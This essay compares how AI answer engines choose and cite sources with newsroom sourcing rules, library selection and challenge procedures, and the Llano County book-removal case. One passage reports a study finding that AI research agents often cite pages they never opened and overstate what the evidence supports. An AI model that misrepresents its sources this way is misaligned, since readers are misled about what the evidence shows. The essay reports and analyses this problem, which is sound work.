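# How AI answer engines should choose their sources: a comparison with newsrooms, libraries and search engines

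## How an AI answer engine chooses its sources

An AI answer engine searches the web and writes a single answer with citations, instead of returning a list of links. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews are examples. Source selection means deciding which pages to retrieve, how much weight to give each one, and which to cite.

Communication scholars use the term "gatekeeper" for a person or system that decides which information reaches the public. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) recounts how they first applied the idea to editors and journalists and later extended it to algorithms that filter and order information. Yang considers AI search products the newest gatekeepers because they write up information as well as retrieve it. This matters to publishers because a search engine that ranks a newspaper eighth still shows its headline to anyone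 who scrolls down, while an answer engine that leaves out the newspaper shows nothing of it.

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's annual Digital News Report, has the best current figures on how many people get news from AI. It puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette, a trade publication, reports no rise in the UK or the US. These figures leave out people who read the AI summaries at the top of Google results pages rather than using a stand-alone chatbot, so the audience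 for answer engines is probably larger.

It is harder to say whether those readers go on to the original story. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Much of that gap exists because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. By these figures, a little under half of those users say they always or often click through. The rest usually see nothing of the publishers beyond the answer itself.

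### One question, step by step

Suppose a reader in Ohio asks an answer engine why electricity bills have gone up. Relevant pages might include a filing with the state regulator, a press release from the utility, a forum thread, and an investigation by a local newspaper. The newspaper's investigation is a useful example because it can drop out at every stage of source selection.

Products differ in detail but share a common outline, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes in the documentation for its own search tool. A language model determines whether the request needs current information. If so, it sends one or more queries to the search tool and receives results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. It can reword the query and search again. Then it writes an answer with citations to the sources. Opening a page requires a separate operation, called fetch.

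An answer engine first decides whether to search at all, and models differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek's model for 584, xAI's Grok for 766 and Anthropic's Claude for 825. Some of the difference comes from the instructions that companies write for their models. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-chat's instructions to an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times the figure for GPT-5.3-chat, so the model itself matters more. Skipping the search isn't necessarily a mistake. Answers to the prompts that models chose not to search for scored higher on factual accuracy than answers to the prompts they did search for, perhaps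 because those questions were easier. But a model that doesn't search relies on its training, so it can't use a newspaper investigation published last week as a source.

If the model does search, it rarely sends the reader's own words. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations donated by 613 users, and found that nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words or terms, while almost all of the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The model also draws on earlier turns of the conversation when it words a query, so two people who type the same question can set off different searches. It can also turn one question into several queries, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a reader wants to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and for "remove weeds without chemicals". Those two queries would plausibly return results from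 different publishers. In the Ohio case, a query about "rate increase approved" leads to the regulator and the utility, while a query about data centers and power demand may lead to the newspaper.

The search tool then looks for matches in an index, a stored catalogue of pages that software called a crawler has collected. It cannot find a story that is missing from the index, which may happen because the newspaper blocked the crawler or because the crawler never found the story. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and its site must be included in those features through Search Console, a dashboard for site owners. The product's developers can restrict the sources further. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, describes how they can list up to 100 domains to allow or to block. Its sample code for a question about a diabetes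 drug allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

The engine ranks the remaining candidates and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the model. In the donated conversations, DeepSeek retrieved about 14 addresses per prompt on average, Claude 17, Grok 41 and ChatGPT 43. These pages and snippets, cited or not, make up the retrieval pool for that question. Google's AI features rely on the ranking systems of its ordinary search engine, and Google says it holds sources to a higher standard on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where the quality of information is critical.

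A model may cite a page from the pool without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of two systems that write long research reports. GPT Luna 5.6 worked almost entirely from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a hundred words, and opened 19% of the pages it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. If the Ohio newspaper placed its main finding in the twelfth paragraph, a model working from the snippet would probably miss it and might still cite the story. The study did not test quick answers, but they probably involve no more reading than research reports do.

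Singha Roy and colleagues had both systems write their reports again, this time with the full text of the cited pages and an instruction to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of claims that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The full text without the instruction helped much less.

The last step is writing the answer and adding links. The model combines what it retrieved with what it learned in training, and it may give the newspaper's finding a paragraph, a clause or nothing. The engine can credit a source in two ways. A citation is a link shown to the user as support for the answer. Attribution means naming, in the answer's text, who reported or said something. Either can appear without the other. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, studied how often answers mention companies, using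 data from a firm that tracks brands in AI answers. When an engine cited a company's own website but had not put the brand in its search queries, the answer named the company 49% of the time on GPT and 58% on Gemini.

Chance also affects several of these steps. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same sets of 200 questions to three answer engines once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sites changed from run to run although the pages behind them hardly did. In one sample about running gear, Tom's Guide had about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%, but the margins of error overlapped, so the apparent lead might be noise. Sielinski works for a company with a commercial interest in such measurements, but one run still cannot show that an engine excludes the Ohio newspaper.

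An omission is the absence of a relevant source from an answer, whether the cause is blocking, ranking, policy or chance. The term does not imply blame, and readers cannot tell from the answer which cause was responsible.

### Admission, weight and disclosure

Most arguments about source selection concern one of three decisions: which sources the engine can use (admission), how much each admitted source counts (weight), and what the engine tells readers about the sources and how it used them (disclosure).

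If a publisher that blocks a crawler has a dispute, it is about admission. An answer that opens with the utility's explanation and leaves the newspaper's evidence for a closing clause raises a question of weight. An answer that repeats the newspaper's finding without naming a source has a disclosure problem, even if it is accurate and gave the newspaper the weight it deserved.

The software does not fully separate these decisions. Ranking sets how much weight a source gets, but there is room for only a few dozen results, so a low enough rank effectively excludes a source. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More links would not help a newspaper that was never indexed, while one whose reporting the engine already uses without credit needs to be credited.

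### Why citations are an incomplete record

Researchers studying what shaped an answer usually start with its citations, because those are visible. But in ordinary use, Grok cites only 2% of the addresses it retrieves, ChatGPT 13%, Claude 20% and DeepSeek 34%, according to Amani and colleagues. Many of the uncited pages were no doubt irrelevant. To find out whether any had mattered, the team split answers into single claims and checked each one against the text of the retrieved pages. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the engine had retrieved but not cited. A further 15% to 20% or more had no support in any retrieved page.

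This is good evidence that citations miss a lot, but it doesn't prove that those claims came from the uncited pages, because the model may have learned the same facts in training. A link under an AI Overview may also lead to a page that agrees with the text but had little to do with producing it. Google explained in an earlier version of *AI features and your website*, its guidance for site owners, that its models identify further supporting pages while they are generating the response.

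Fuller logs would help, and some exist. OpenAI offers developers a list of every address that the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations. Outsiders cannot always trust such logs to be complete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the relevant pages that engines visited with the pages they cited, using about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten sites and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite nearly everything they visited, but the researchers attributed this to a trimmed log, because 7% of the citations led to pages that the log did not contain. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but checking a company's conduct against its own records is still a problem.

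Auditors also cannot check pages that they cannot open. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models and tried to download every cited page, but succeeded with only 58% of the distinct addresses. The failures were concentrated among forums and question-and-answer sites, which block automated visitors, so the study could report least about a type of source that its researchers considered among the most likely to cause trouble.

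### Patterns and norms

Even a perfect record would describe only patterns in what the products do. No number of these patterns would establish a norm, which is a standard for what the products should do.

Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, while neither site appeared in Claude's results. Two people can accept this finding and judge it differently. Someone who thinks an answer should rest on edited publications will count it in Claude's favor, while someone who values first-hand accounts from ordinary people will see a serious omission. The researchers leave open whether such preferences amount to harmful bias, which is the right conclusion given their evidence.

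An audit's vocabulary can also introduce norms. The same study reports that engines tend to cite "more authoritative" domains, and it measures authority with the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity. The cited pages did come from more popular sites than the retrieved pages, but calling those sites authoritative assumes that popularity is a sound reason to trust a source, which is disputed. Words such as "concentrated", "biased" and "low-quality" need the same care, since each implies a comparison with some proper distribution of sources that the auditor has to take from elsewhere.

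In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a rule on Google that is a norm in the full sense. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI, which is a duty about admission. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute that content clearly and accurately, and explain its approach to the public, which are duties of disclosure. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* adds that Google may not penalise a publisher for opting out of the AI features by pushing it down the ordinary search results, so a choice about admission in one product cannot reduce the publisher's weight in another. An audit could help show whether Google complies, but it could not have produced the rule, which rests on a view of what a dominant search company owes publishers. The rule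 also covers little of what an answer engine owes its readers, such as whether it should give the Ohio newspaper's investigation more weight than the utility's press release. Newsrooms have had to settle such questions for much longer than software companies have.

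## Newsroom rules for sources

Two of the best-known sets of newsroom rules come from Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), news agencies that sell their reports to other outlets. The BBC, the UK's public broadcaster, has long, detailed Editorial Guidelines. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a US membership organization, has a Code of Ethics short enough to fit on a poster.

The three news organizations have editorial control, meaning that people responsible for accuracy review the work before and after publication. The Associated Press warned staff in a 2008 edition of its standards that violations could lead to anything from an admonishment to dismissal. SPJ can only advise, because its code is voluntary. Its members approved a revision in October 2026, the first in 12 years, with 93% in favor, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as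 journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision keeps the four principles of the 2014 edition: seek truth and report it, minimize harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. A new line in the draft, which appears in ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), makes journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use. The drafters had AI in mind but left the term out so that the code would not become outdated.

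### First-hand evidence and corroboration

Newsrooms prefer primary sources, which are original documents, datasets or first-hand statements, to second-hand accounts. According to Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed it. The BBC asks staff to gather information first-hand and, where they can't, to talk to people with first-hand knowledge. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) recommends original sources "whenever possible" and asks journalists to give the public access to source material where relevant.

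In the Ohio case, the regulator's filing is the primary source for how much rates rose and when. It may be a weak source on why they rose, because much of a rate filing is the utility's own argument for the increase. This is one reason newsrooms corroborate claims, which means checking them against another source. Reuters tells its journalists to cross-check wherever possible and to try to disprove their own stories as well as prove them. The BBC tells staff to be reluctant to rely on a single source. PBS, the US public broadcaster, generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before a program includes breaking news or a controversial assertion.

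An independent source has its own access to the facts and no stake in the outcome. Suppose the AP reports that an Ohio utility overcharged its customers, and five news sites reprint the report. Only the AP's reporter has interviewed anyone or read the utility's accounts. If the AP is wrong, all five sites are wrong too, so together they count as one source.

If one report in 20 is wrong, reprinting a report five times leaves the risk of error at one in 20. If a second reporter investigated independently and was wrong equally often, the chance of both being wrong would be one in 400. But reporters are seldom fully independent. If both called the same utility spokesperson, they share a source, and the second story reduces the risk much less.

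A newsroom can trust a news agency and still count reprints of its report as a single source. The BBC will run a reputable agency's report without confirming it, as long as it credits the agency. But copies of a report are easily mistaken for confirmation of it. In 2014 the Society of Professional Journalists' *Ethics Code Revision Project* urged journalists to verify what other media had reported, because outlets often repeat each other's stories without checking them.

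### Anonymous and interested sources

An anonymous source in a news story is usually anonymous only to the public. Potter points out in *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink* that the reporter knows who the source is. Often an editor does too, so they can judge whether the person was in a position to know. Nobody can judge this for most posters in a forum thread about electricity bills.

The AP allows material from an anonymous source on three conditions: the material is information, not opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report; the source refuses to provide it on the record; and the source is reliable and well placed to know. Reporters must normally also look for a second source. Reuters requires special authorization for a story that rests on one anonymous source. The BBC refers serious allegations from anonymous sources to its director of editorial policy, who considers the public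 interest, the source's credibility and whether the accused has had a chance to respond, according to a summary in The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*. SPJ's 2014 code leaves the decision to the journalist but would reserve anonymity for people who face harm and have information nobody else can supply.

The Associated Press' *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005) reports a survey in which about one in four of the editors who responded said they never let reporters quote anonymous sources. One editor admitted that his paper's rules would have excluded Deep Throat, the FBI official who helped the Washington Post with its Watergate reporting. A total ban would protect readers from some false stories but would also keep some true and important ones from being published, which is why the larger organizations chose conditions and approvals instead.

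A newsroom can easily mistake one source for several, as Newsweek did in 2005. The magazine reported that US military investigators had confirmed that interrogators at Guantánamo Bay flushed a Quran down a toilet. It credited "sources", but the claim rested on one unnamed government official. Before publication, the reporters showed the item to a senior Defense Department official, who disputed a different part of it, and they took the official's silence on the Quran claim as confirmation. Protests followed in Afghanistan and at least 15 people died, although the US military's top general relayed a commander's view that the article had not caused the violence. The source then told Newsweek he was no longer sure he had seen the claim in the report he had described.

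Newsweek retracted the story and changed its rules. Only the most senior editors, or people they appointed, could approve an anonymous source. Newsweek would also no longer count an official's failure to object as a second source. The second change matters more because it dealt with the specific mistake. An official may stay silent for many reasons, including not knowing the answer.

An interested source has a political, commercial or institutional stake in the matter it describes. Newsrooms rarely exclude such sources, because people with a stake often have the facts. Reuters tells journalists to weigh a source's motive and to talk to every side of a dispute. Under SPJ's 2014 code, journalists should identify sources clearly so that the public can judge their "reliability and motivations". The utility's press release is good evidence of how the utility explains the increase, but much weaker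 evidence that the explanation is right. The same is true of a council's account of its decisions, which answer engines sometimes cite instead of the local newspaper.

Associated Press reporters must attribute any disputable fact that the agency did not witness, gather or confirm itself. Reuters also requires credit for material from rivals and warns that omitting it may lead to charges of plagiarism. Attribution also helps other journalists see where a claim started, so they can distinguish a reprint from a second investigation.

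### Reply, due impartiality and correction

All four organizations want journalists to approach the people they criticize. The BBC normally gives a right of reply to anyone who faces an allegation of wrongdoing or a strong and damaging critique. The AP requires its journalists to make significant efforts to reach them and to allow a reasonable time for an answer. Under SPJ's 2014 code, journalists should seek them out "diligently". This is fair, and it also catches mistakes. If the Ohio newspaper has misread a table in the filing, the utility's staff are most likely to notice, and a phone call before publication lets them say so.

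The organizations differ most on impartiality. The BBC must follow the UK's broadcasting rules and owes its audience "due impartiality". "Due" means adequate and appropriate to the subject, the type of program and what the audience is likely to expect. It does not require equal time for every view or neutrality about basic democratic principles. The BBC's 2025 revision of its guidelines moved impartiality ahead of accuracy in the running order, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Reuters asks its journalists to "strive for balance and freedom from bias". SPJ's 2014 code calls for fairness and an open exchange of views but has no rule about how to divide space between those views.

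Readers seem to want both accuracy and impartiality. In *Value of BBC News*, a survey report on the UK government's website, 54% of people named accuracy as one of the things that matter most when choosing a news provider, and 49% named unbiased news. People who did not value BBC News complained mostly of bias. An organization can define impartiality carefully and still fail to persuade part of its audience that it meets the definition.

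The rules on correction are simpler and more alike. Reuters promises to fix errors "promptly, clearly and comprehensively". SPJ's 2014 code adds that corrections should be prominent and explain what was wrong. The AP tells staff to label a correction as a correction, and to alert both readers and the outlets that subscribe to its service. The outlets need to be told because, if the AP corrects only its own copy, the five sites in the earlier example may leave the error up for years.

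### Reliance on officials

Classic research on news sources suggests that newsrooms can follow these rules and still rely mostly on powerful people. In *Reporters and Officials* (1973), Leon Sigal studied some 2,850 front-page stories from the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1949 and 1969. US and foreign government officials made up about three-quarters of the sources. Well over half of the information came through routine channels such as press conferences, press releases and official proceedings, and only about a quarter came through reporters' own initiative.

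Herbert Gans spent years observing staff at two US television networks and two news magazines for *Deciding What's News* (1979). He found that journalists have little time, so they favor sources who have been useful before, who can supply a lot of information quickly and whose position makes them look trustworthy. Officials meet all three criteria. Gans compared the relationship between sources and journalists to a dance in which either can lead, and found that sources usually did.

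In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of how the British press covered mugging in the early 1970s, Stuart Hall and colleagues made the stronger claim that the rules themselves produce the dependence. Because journalists must be impartial and authoritative, they turn first to accredited people such as police officers, judges and ministers. These "primary definers" supply the first account of what the problem is. Critics may get space later, but they have to respond to a question someone else has framed. In Ohio, if the first stories describe the increase as the cost of repairing an old grid, a campaigner who blames data centers must begin by arguing about repairs.

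The sociologist Philip Schlesinger replied in 1990 that official sources often disagree with each other, compete for coverage and fail to get it. A regulator may contradict a utility, and a minister may leak against a colleague. Hall's theory also has trouble explaining why outsiders sometimes win the argument over how to describe a problem. Sigal's figures need careful interpretation too, because the front pages of two papers that specialize in national politics will quote many officials, and a story about a regulator's decision ought to quote the regulator.

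Schlesinger is right that "primary definers" do not always win, but the underlying concern remains valid, particularly where officials agree. In May 2004 the New York Times told readers that some of its reporting on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion had not been rigorous enough. Much of it had come from Iraqi exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and US officials who favored an invasion had often confirmed the exiles' accounts. Some officials later acknowledged that the exiles had misled them too, so their apparent corroboration was, at least in part, a repetition of the same information. Both groups also had an interest in the outcome, so strictly applying the ordinary test of independence would have given the paper reason to doubt them.

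SPJ has tried to address the imbalance. Its 2014 code told journalists to "give voice to the voiceless". CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reported that the drafters of the 2026 revision replaced this phrase after one of them objected that such people have always had voices and journalists have ignored them. The new instruction is to counter the unfair marginalization of people with less power. Neither version sets a limit on the number of official sources.

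### False balance

Presenting both sides can mislead readers when the evidence strongly favors one of them. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it, although climate scientists were far from equally divided.

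The BBC says due impartiality already forbids false balance, because a view should get the weight that the evidence supports. Its staff have not always applied the rule. In August 2017 a BBC radio program interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and critic of climate policy, who wrongly claimed that average global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The presenter did not challenge the claim, and in 2018 Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, found a breach of its accuracy rules. Later that year the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a climate change denier to balance a report.

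This reply works well for settled science but less well for a question like the Ohio one, where experts may honestly disagree about how much data centers, fuel prices and grid repairs each contribute. An editor has to judge how settled the matter is before deciding how much weight each view is due, and an editor who judges wrongly can shut out a minority that later turns out to be right. Giving each view equal space is also a decision about weight, and often a bad one, but it probably tempts journalists who are short of time or expertise because they don't have to judge how settled the matter is.

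### Rules under deadline

Critics can also point out that journalists break their own rules when they are in a hurry. On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the border with Ukraine. The AP sent an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, which raised the prospect of a clash between Russia and NATO. Its only source was an unnamed senior US intelligence official. The news site Semafor reported on internal messages in which AP staff discussed whether they needed a second source, and one of them could not imagine that a US intelligence official would be wrong about this. The official was wrong, and investigators soon concluded that the missile was most likely a Ukrainian air defense missile that had gone astray.

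The AP's rules allow a single anonymous source only in rare cases, when an authoritative person gives enough detail to leave no doubt. The AP seems to have accepted the official's rank in place of that detail, as Gans would have predicted. It replaced the story with a correction that explained the error, and dismissed the reporter. By then, outlets around the world had carried the original, and a reader who checked several of them would have found what looked like wide agreement.

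Nobody knows how often such breaches happen. In an SPJ survey, 68% of respondents from the public said they had seen unethical journalism in the past year, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (June 2026). That figure is based on respondents' impressions, so it doesn't measure how often journalists broke the rules.

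Some evidence suggests that enforcement helps. In 2016, after readers complained about unnamed sources, the New York Times began to require that an editor approve each one and that at least one editor know the person's identity. A few months later, its standards editor reported that anonymous sourcing had fallen by around 30%, according to IJNet's *What every journalist should know about anonymous sources*. The newspaper was measuring its own performance, and fewer anonymous sources need not mean fewer errors. Still, the drop came after editors had to approve each case, which suggests that written standards have little effect unless someone applies them.

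### What an answer engine can adopt

Reporters question people and obtain unpublished documents, while an answer engine mostly selects from what others have already published. If no journalist has asked for the Ohio utility's internal forecasts, better ranking will not put them in the answer. Tom Rosenstiel, who advised SPJ on its revision, told CJR that the press is now less a gatekeeper than an annotator of what people have heard elsewhere. That makes the two jobs more alike, although a journalist can still phone the person who made a claim.

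The independence rule applies to answer engines almost unchanged. An engine can compare the wording of the pages it retrieves, look for agency credits and trace a figure back to the earliest page that contains it. Several dozen pages may contain only a handful of separate investigations. Counting original sources instead of web addresses keeps an engine from overrating whatever the agencies covered, and gives the Ohio newspaper its proper weight as the only outlet that did its own reporting.

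Attribution rules should also apply to answer engines, and more strictly. Under the AP's standard, a reporter can leave out the credit for a fact that the agency has confirmed. An answer engine hasn't witnessed events or interviewed anyone, so by the same logic it should attribute nearly every disputable claim in its answer. Answers can still be readable. A link is enough for the date of the rate increase, and one short sentence can name two sources: "the utility blames repairs, but the newspaper found that most of the money went elsewhere." When a story relies on an anonymous official, the engine should name the newsroom as well, because only the newsroom knows who the official is.

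Newsroom rules on corrections need some adjustment for answer engines. A newspaper can attach a correction to the article that was wrong, but an engine writes a new answer each time, and the faulty one may survive only in a user's chat history. The company could fix the cause and notify users who received the error, much as the AP alerts its subscribers. It would also need to ensure that the engine prefers a corrected article to old reprints of the original. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC have graded AI answers on sourcing and other newsroom criteria, but grading an answer afterwards does not alert the person who read it to its errors.

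A product that answers within seconds has no direct equivalent to interviewing. The nearest substitute is to look for the closest published record, such as the regulator's hearing transcript rather than a summary, and to admit what that record leaves open. Reuters already requires its reporters to "be explicit about what you don't know". An answer engine could tell the Ohio reader that no published source breaks down the increase by cause, which would be more useful than a confident guess assembled from press releases.

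The right of reply is harder to replace. An engine can search for the utility's published response and report it with its date, since a statement made before the newspaper's investigation does not answer it. If the search finds nothing, the answer should not imply that the utility declined to comment, because the engine did not contact it. The best available reply is often the one the newspaper obtained before publishing, which is another reason to read the whole article rather than a snippet. These steps do not protect a person whom the engine itself accuses by combining two sources wrongly. No newsroom has asked the person to respond to that accusation, so the company would need to check such claims before showing them and make sure complaints reach someone with the authority to correct the answer.

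## Selection rules in libraries and on Wikipedia

Librarians' work is closer to source selection than reporters' work is, because librarians choose among things that other people have published and rarely produce the information themselves. They also answer to a public that pays for their choices. Wikipedia's volunteer editors also choose among published sources, then write a summary with citations, much as an answer engine does.

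### A library's written policy

The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for US librarians, adopted its Library Bill of Rights in 1939. In it, the ALA asks libraries to provide all points of view on current and historical issues, and not to remove material because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". The document has no legal force, so a library that wants to follow it needs its own policy. The ALA publishes a toolkit for writing one.

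The American Library Association's *Selection Criteria* offers public libraries a sample list of more than two dozen standards. Some concern the item itself, such as its authority, objectivity, depth and currency. Others include the needs of the community, the cost, requests from patrons, and how the item relates to what the library already owns. An item does not have to meet every standard, and each library decides which ones matter most. Staff may buy a book with poor reviews, for example, because it is the only one on its subject.

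Newsroom codes have no real equivalent of that last standard, but it suits answer engines well because a page's value depends partly on what else is in the retrieval pool. If the pool already contains the Ohio utility's press release, another page making the utility's case adds little, even if it is accurate and well written. A tenants' group's account of unpaid bills might add more.

A library's governing board is formally responsible for the collection, but the American Library Association's *Responsibility for Selection* advises boards to leave the final decisions to professional staff. Patrons, teachers and administrators can recommend titles. The board approves the selection criteria in advance, and the staff apply them to particular books.

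Librarians also remove old stock, which they call weeding. The American Library Association's *Collection Maintenance and Weeding* bases these decisions on accuracy, currency, relevancy and practical matters such as space and the number of copies. One common method is MUSTIE, an acronym for six factors that the Fifth Circuit (2025), a US federal appeals court, listed in a case about a Texas library: misleading, ugly (damaged), superseded, trivial, irrelevant (seldom borrowed) and available elsewhere. An answer engine needs a similar process, because a page about last year's electricity rates can stay in an index long after the regulator has replaced them.

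People can also use weeding to hide other reasons for removing a book. The American Library Association warns against using it on controversial material, but its *Evaluating Library Collections* also says that libraries should apply their ordinary policies when evaluating works whose views now seem outdated, offensive or harmful. A librarian who discards an old book about women's place in the home could be removing superseded information or an unwelcome opinion, and the record might look the same in either case.

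### How a formal challenge works

A patron who objects to a book normally talks to a supervisor or the director first, and can fill in a form if that doesn't settle the matter. Under the American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration*, updated in November 2026, staff acknowledge the form, explain the steps and timetable, and note whether the patron reviewed the whole work. They then prepare a file for the director with the selection criteria the book meets, its awards, a list of positive reviews, how often patrons have borrowed it and how many nearby libraries own it. The file doesn't have to include negative reviews, so the procedure starts with a presumption in favor of keeping the book.

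A committee may then review the challenged book. The American Library Association's *Reconsideration Committees* recommends an odd number of members, to prevent ties. Every member is expected to read the entire book. The committee can recommend keeping the book where it is, moving it or removing it, and its report includes both majority and minority opinions. The book stays in circulation during the review, and the complainant receives a written decision.

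The American Library Association's *Statement of Policy* has two safeguards worth copying. No employee or administrator should be able to remove an item alone, and people who want to keep a work should have the same right of appeal as people who want it removed. If a library heard only from objectors, its collection would shrink over time, even if it treated each objection fairly.

Complaints can also overwhelm a library. Some people challenge long lists of titles found online, so the toolkit suggests limits, such as one challenge a month or three a year per person, and a period during which a decision stands. But if a library tightly restricts who may complain, people who cannot use the procedure may look for a way around it. An AI company that invited challenges to its sources would have to handle far more complaints than a library, since software can now write a plausible one in seconds.

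### Asheim's distinction

In 1953 the American librarian Lester Asheim asked, in *Not Censorship But Selection*, what difference it makes to a reader whether customs officers, a pressure group or a librarian kept *Ulysses* out of the library, since the reader goes without the book in all three cases. Asheim thought librarians were too pleased with their own answer that they select and other people censor.

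Asheim rejected the defense that a librarian controls only one building, because in many towns the library was the only real supplier of books, so its refusal worked as a ban. He also rejected the appeal to librarians' professional standards, because censors use the same ones: the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. All of these are subjective enough for people to mistake disagreement for a defect in the book.

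According to Asheim, selectors and censors differ in how they apply the standards. A selector tries "to find reasons to keep the book", while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. He drew two practical tests from this. Selectors judge the whole work and what is in it, while censors pick out words and passages and may ask about the author's politics, religion or marriage. He also argued that a librarian who turns down a book to avoid trouble is censoring it, even if nobody has complained yet.

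Librarians still use Asheim's essay, and Pinnell-Stevens's *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* applied it to the internet. But the essay relies on motives, which outsiders cannot see and people describe flatteringly. Asheim knew this and advised checking what people say against what they do.

Asheim's distinction between looking for reasons to include and looking for reasons to reject is harder to apply when an answer has room for only five sources. Suppose an answer engine has retrieved 40 pages about Ohio electricity bills. There is a reason to include nearly all of them. A press release gives the utility's position, a forum thread contains real bills, and an old explainer defines the technical terms. The engine still has to leave out 35 pages, and it can only choose them by identifying which are worse. Asheim accepted that libraries cannot buy everything, but a library with 50,000 books has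 room for a doubtful title, while an engine with five places has to leave out a better source to include a doubtful one.

So "look for reasons to include" cannot decide which source gets the fifth place in an answer. It works better as a rule about which sources may compete for a place. Replacing the newspaper with a page that has better evidence is selection, but Asheim would call it censorship if the company dropped the newspaper because the newspaper is suing it or because a politician might complain. Limited space would not be the reason for that exclusion. A standing block on a site also needs a stronger justification than a low rank does, because it excludes every future story before anyone has read it.

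The engine can also follow Asheim's preference for variety if it judges the five sources as a set. Five pages that repeat the utility's explanation may each deserve inclusion, but together they are a poor selection.

Asheim's ban on judging the author needs a bigger change for answer engines. Readers can judge a novel for themselves, but they usually cannot check the evidence behind a factual answer, so engines have to give some weight to the publisher's record of accuracy, though not to its opinions. Engines that choose and cite pages based on a short snippet fail Asheim's other test, which is to judge the whole work.

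### The Llano County case

US courts have recently had to decide whether the law can enforce a distinction like Asheim's. In April 2022, seven library patrons in Llano County, Texas, sued county officials over the removal of 17 books, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan, books about transgender children and several picture books about farting. Officials generally testified that the removals were routine weeding, but the patrons said the county was responding to complaints about the books' contents.

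In March 2023 a district judge sided with the patrons and ordered the library to put the books back. In June 2024 a panel of three appeals judges reduced the number to be returned to eight, but disagreed about the other nine. The full Fifth Circuit then reheard the case and, on May 23, 2025, ruled for the county by ten votes to seven. The majority accepted that county commissioners had ordered the removals in response to public complaints, but held that this made no difference because the constitutional right to receive information does not allow anyone to challenge a library's choice of books.

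The majority gave three main reasons. It saw no logical difference between removing a book and declining to buy it, so a right to contest removals would let patrons sue over purchasing decisions too. It thought judges could not apply a test of motive consistently, since calling a racist book "inaccurate" is often another way of rejecting its viewpoint. It also noted that patrons could still buy the book or borrow it elsewhere. The opinion quoted instructions from a weeding handbook, published by the ALA, to discard items with stereotypes or outdated thinking. The judges called this viewpoint discrimination, which the ALA had opposed in court.

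The dissenting judges replied that the ruling would permit government censorship in every section of every public library in the region. They did not think a right to contest removals would require libraries to buy particular books.

Only seven of the 17 judges joined the part of the opinion that described a library's collection as the government's own speech, which would put the collection beyond this kind of challenge. That part had no majority, as ABA Journal reported. Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies* (2025), a law firm's summary, nevertheless treats it as part of the ruling and notes that it conflicts with a decision of another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit.

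The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, without giving a reason. The ruling therefore stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025), but it does not settle the question nationally. Litigation continues elsewhere, and in October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit held that lawyers can question school board members under oath about removing library books, according to Waagmeester's *School board members can be deposed for removing library books* (2026). Courts in that region may therefore hear direct evidence about the motives that the Fifth Circuit thought judges should not examine.

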